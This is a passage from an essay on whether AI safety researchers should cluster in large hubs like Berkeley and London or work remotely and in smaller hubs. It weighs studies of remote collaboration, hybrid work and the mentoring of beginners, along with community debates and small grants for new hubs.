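Moretti's percentages are harder to apply because it is unclear which cluster a safety researcher belongs to. If the cluster is all AI researchers in the Bay Area, another hundred safety researchers in Berkeley would barely change its size, but someone moving there from a town with no AI researchers would still be joining a much larger cluster. The Microsoft estimate somewhat supports the argument for living near a frontier lab, though Moretti measured patents, which most safety researchers aren't trying to produce.

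Higher valuations and larger venture rounds do not carry over to AI safety. Safety researchers depend on a few grantmakers, who can send money anywhere, even if they find it easier to trust people they have met. The Danish result probably matters little to technical researchers. Dahl and Sorenson suspect that local roots help mainly with raising money and hiring, and most safety funders and staff are already in the hubs. Someone who works on their own country's AI policy could lose much more by leaving.

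Lerner and Malmendier's finding is the riskiest to apply to AI safety. Former founders had learned from customers and investors whether their ideas worked, while senior safety researchers have rarely had such clear feedback. If senior researchers talked newcomers out of unusual projects, the field would show less variation, as the Harvard sections did, but nobody could be sure that the abandoned projects were the bad ones.

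## What is the case for remote work and more locations?

People who don't move to Berkeley or London can work remotely, join a smaller hub near home, or stay where they are and visit the large hubs a few times a year. A researcher in a shared office in Sydney still has colleagues in the room, unlike one working alone at home. Most of the evidence is about remote work, which seems to hamper new ideas and the training of beginners.

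### Distant teams and new ideas

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) compares teams based in one city with teams spread across several, using 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents.

Lin and colleagues used later citations to measure how far each paper broke with earlier work. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its sources. The score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*). They call a paper with a positive score disruptive, because later researchers mostly treated it as a fresh starting point. The score undervalues some useful work. For example, a paper that carefully checks an existing safety method would usually count as developing earlier research.

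As the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 km, the share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22%. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and individual authors, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point (20.4% against 19.5%). Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) reports doubt about whether distance causes even the remaining gap. Researchers may, for instance, keep their boldest ideas for colleagues they see every day and share routine projects with people far away.

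The study also used journals' statements of what each author contributed. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in one-city teams and 51% in distant ones. In one-city teams, two authors were as likely to conceive a project together when one was far more cited than the other as when they were equals. In distant teams, the chance fell from 33% for equally cited authors to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Lin and colleagues note that one-city pairs may more often be students and their supervisors. Still, a newcomer who works remotely with a well-known researcher will probably run experiments more often than choose the question.

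Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, reached a different conclusion about recent years, although Frey worked on both studies. They followed teams that kept the same members as those members moved from one institution to several. On average, the chance of disruptive research fell by about two percentage points, from a base of roughly 10%. But the effect shrank in the 2010s and then became positive. Splitting up also did less harm where members had better broadband, so Chen and colleagues attribute the change to video calls and shared documents. Bloom, an economist who studies remote work, argues in TurnTo23's *Leading researcher on remote work says it improves innovation* that remote work was increasing innovation by 2023.

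Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found a penalty in every period. Unlike them, Chen and colleagues count two institutions in the same city as distant and call only the top tenth of scores disruptive. Papers from the 2010s have had less time to collect citations, so their scores are less certain in both studies.

Neither study is much of an argument against small hubs. Both count a team as distant when its own members are in different places, so four colleagues at one institute in Lisbon count as working together, just as they would in Berkeley. The results are evidence against splitting up a team, but they don't show that all teams should be in the same city.

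Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million preprints in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*. They found that scientists began collaborating over longer distances after the pandemic, while new papers drew fewer citations in their first year. They suspect that the loss of unplanned conversations lowered quality. But the decline in citations is for preprints in general, and many other things changed around 2020. Lin and colleagues had found that papers by more distant teams were cited more on average, so greater distance alone is a poor explanation for the decline.

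### Ideas over video

In a 2022 study in Nature, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned people to work in person or online, so the results didn't depend on who chooses to work remotely. In a laboratory experiment described by Stanford GSB, teams in the same room produced 15% to 20% more ideas than teams working online. They then tested 1,490 engineers at a multinational company with staff in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal. According to SHRM, randomly matched pairs spent about an hour thinking up products, either in person or by video, and those who met in person had more ideas and more original ones.

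Pairs on video were just as good at choosing among their ideas. Scientific American reports that the ideas the engineers chose were of similar quality in both groups. Brucks and Levav think that focusing on a screen narrows people's thinking, which makes it harder to come up with many ideas but may not affect how well they choose one.

This evidence is good for an hour of brainstorming but weak for a year of research. It also doesn't account for cost. If two people on video had 20% fewer ideas but their meeting cost only 40% as much, each idea would cost half as much. Researchers who already have more ideas than they can test would lose little by meeting online.

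A team can also meet in person for the stage where it helps most. In IZA's *In-person collaboration boosts creativity in virtual teams*, Christian Grund, Christine Harbring and Lisa Klinkenberg also found that teams were more creative in person. Their experiment suggests that alternating between in-person and virtual work may combine the benefits of both.

### Two days a week at home

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports a randomised trial of hybrid work among 1,612 graduate employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company where Liang also works. For six months, staff born on odd-numbered days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest worked in the office all week.

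In a six-month trial by Bloom and colleagues, hybrid work cut the share of employees who quit from 7.2% to 4.8%. The study found no difference in promotions or performance reviews, including scores for innovation, over two years, and the 653 software engineers in the trial wrote as much code either way. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%. The company gave everyone the option of hybrid work once the trial ended, so the later reviews show that six months of it did no lasting damage, but are weaker evidence about the effect of two years.

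These employees had been at the company for more than six years on average, so they already knew their jobs, and they still worked in the office with their teams three days a week. Constellation asks its visiting fellows to spend about as much time in the office. The trial therefore supports letting people in a hub work from home on some days, but it doesn't test whether they could work from another continent.

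The timing of office days seems to matter too. Economists at Essex and Chicago found that staff on hybrid schedules were less likely to come up with innovative ideas than staff who were always in the office, according to SciTechDaily. Innovation suffered most in teams whose members came in on different days. At Trip.com, everyone in the scheme had the same days at home.

Bloom is less enthusiastic about fully remote work, which he says in the Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future* can be associated with productivity about 10% lower than in similar office jobs. Companies accept this because they save on rent and wages. A safety organisation might instead accept it because the best candidate may be unable to move.

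### Beginners and hiring

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. Some teams had sat together and others were already spread out. The office closures in 2020 and the company's orders to return in 2022 and 2023 affected the first group much more. By comparing the two groups, Emanuel and colleagues estimated that sitting near teammates increased feedback on code by 18.3% and improved the code.

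Younger and newer engineers got most of the benefit. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near colleagues, presumably because they spent some of their time helping them. Emanuel and colleagues also found tentative signs in national data that remote work has harmed young graduates. In jobs that people can do from home, young graduates' unemployment has stayed high relative to that of older graduates.

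The people who can most easily leave a hub are often the ones whose presence helps others most. A senior safety researcher might get more done in a quiet town and be right to move there, but beginners in Berkeley would then have one less experienced person to learn from.

The best recent evidence for remote work comes from a study of mobile apps. Song, Liu and Agarwal (2026), in *Remote Work*, followed 1,782 apps whose makers began offering remote jobs at different times between 2020 and 2023. They compared each app with others whose makers had not yet done so. Major releases rose by 10.0% and new features by 11.1%, and the share of features copied from competitors did not rise. Teams that had taken part in open-source projects, where strangers build separate pieces of a program, gained more.

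Song and colleagues think wider hiring was part of the reason, since teams grew and acquired more skills. But they date the start of remote work from the first job advertisement that allows it, and a company that advertises for developers is often expanding anyway. They ran several checks for other causes, including matching similar apps, but the effects of growth and remote work remain hard to separate. App features are easier to divide among people than an unclear research question, so the result applies best to safety work such as building software tools or running a fixed set of tests.

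### People who cannot move

Many people with useful experience have a partner with a job, children at school or a parent who needs care. Advocates of more hubs think this keeps mid-career professionals out of AI safety, because many of its jobs require or favour moving. A 45-year-old security engineer usually can't spend three months in Berkeley on short notice the way a recent graduate can, even if they're convinced the work matters.

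Visa rules keep others from moving. The main American and British work visas require an employer to sponsor the applicant, so they don't help people who want to move first and look for work afterwards. Both countries have routes for people with exceptional records, but few newcomers have one. Cost is another obstacle, especially for people from poorer countries. In 2022, an effective altruist who wanted the movement's American centre to shift to the East Coast pointed out that many members in the Bay Area worked remotely anyway, so they were paying some of the world's highest rents mainly to be near other members.

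Supporters of large hubs can reply that an office near home doesn't give people what they would move to a hub for. Critics of the East Coast proposal said that new organisations there would be farther from funders and from one another, and that Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart to count as one hub because people there could not easily meet every week. According to the proposal itself, people already working on AI safety in the Bay Area might be best placed there.

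This reply is strongest for people who are free to move. Without a local office, people who aren't free to move would work alone or stay out of the field, so the office only has to be better than those options.

### Would new hubs drain the old ones?

Current advocates of more AI safety hubs propose shared offices in cities with plenty of technical talent, such as Seattle, Austin and Montreal. The offices would house new organisations, independent researchers, students and remote staff of organisations based elsewhere. The advocates also raise four objections to their own plan. People who could run a good hub have other valuable things to do. An office needs local researchers, but the local community has trouble growing without an office. Hubs are expensive, though the advocates think money is not usually what limits the field. Finally, a new hub may draw people away from the Bay Area, London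 or Washington and harm those places more than it helps its own city.

Moretti's estimate for inventors gives a rough idea of how large that harm might be. Suppose 50 people leave a hub of 1,000 for a new city. If a cluster 10% larger makes each person 0.66% more productive, those who stay lose about 0.3% each, or the work of three people in total. Those who leave lose about 18% each, or the work of nine people. To make up for both losses, the new hub would need to attract only about 14 people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. The estimate may not hold for safety research or for such a small cluster, and losing 50 mentors would be worse than losing 50 average researchers.

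When rationalists debated leaving Berkeley in 2020, some complained that it had been drawing the best organisers away from other cities for years, leaving local groups to shrink or close. People who are good at running a local group often want a job in the field, so they move to where the jobs are. One participant thought a single hub was best for advancing one organisation quickly, but many hubs were better for spreading ideas and finding new uses for them.

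The founder of Lisbon's AI safety hub proposes sending experienced founders to cities without a hub for three to six months to start one. They would give a local organiser ownership from the start and keep advising from abroad. In Portugal, the hub's founder found people who were already interested in AI safety and had nowhere to go. A critic replied that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that existing groups could give the same advice without sending anyone. The plan would measure success partly by whether at least five people from each city win places on further fellowships or get safety jobs. If those fellowships and jobs are in London or Berkeley, a new hub could meet this target by sending its best people away.

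Advocates also hope that separate communities will think more independently than one large one. They say that British and Bay Area researchers already have different priorities and improve each other's work by arguing. Distance alone won't ensure independence, since people in Sydney and Seattle can read the same forums and apply to the same few funders. A local hub probably gains more independence if it has its own university, government contacts or funding.

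### Remote programmes and small hubs

Much of the training outside the large hubs happens online. AI Safety Camp puts people into project teams that meet remotely, SPAR pairs part-time participants with mentors, and Apart Research runs short research contests that people can enter from anywhere. These programs suit people who want to find out whether they like the work before leaving a job.

Support for dispersal comes partly from Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a programme that brings people to Berkeley and London. Kidd gives grants through Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, and asks there for proposals for AI safety spaces outside the Bay Area and London, suggesting Japan, France and Bangalore. The grants include $5,167 to keep the Sydney AI Safety Hub going, $14,901 to help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), $2,500 for a group in Los Angeles and $1,609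 for one in Nepal. Kidd has also given Apart Research several grants of $5,000.

These are one donor's contributions, not whole budgets, but they are small by the standards of the large hubs. The TARA grant is slightly more than the annual cost of one place at the Lightcone Offices. The list shows what Kidd thought was worth trying but doesn't include results.

A search found no comparison of remote training and MATS that measures how many graduates get safety jobs and allows for differences in selection and funding. As with Constellation's past participants, selection may explain much of the success of MATS graduates. MATS participants also work full-time, so it is hard to separate the effect of meeting in person from that of working more hours. If someone completes a remote programme and later MATS, both programmes can count the same job as a success. A fairer test would randomly assign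 borderline applicants to in-person or remote places with the same mentors, hours and pay.

### Visiting instead of moving

*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?* describes a typical case, based on several real people, of someone who has a wonderful weekend at a Berkeley event, moves there, and is disappointed to find that half of their new friends live in Austin, Seattle or New York. The others have jobs and live an hour away, and lunch is no longer provided. The writer had a similar weekend in New York, noticed that the people they liked best came from Boston, and moved to Boston instead.

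One commenter had the opposite experience. They moved from New York to Berkeley and have thrived there more than in any other city, but they have an unlimited appetite for company. They had heard that people who arrived without a job in the community could take years to find friends there. They thought many other cities would do for someone content with a weekly meetup and two festivals a year.

Visits are cheap compared with moving. Kidd's grants towards individual trips run from about $500 to $2,000. A visit can also cover the stages of research where being together seems to help most. Collaborators could meet for a week to choose a question and design the experiments, then go home to run them, which is close to the division of labour Lin and colleagues observed. The Harvard imaging experiment suggests that a well-planned evening can be enough to start a collaboration.

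Visits help beginners less, because the feedback that Emanuel and colleagues measured came from sitting near the same people day after day. A beginner would probably gain more from one stay of several months than from the same number of days spread over several years. Graham gives similar advice, which is to go to the centre of a field for a while and then come home, but a long stay still requires a visa, housing and a desk near people willing to help.
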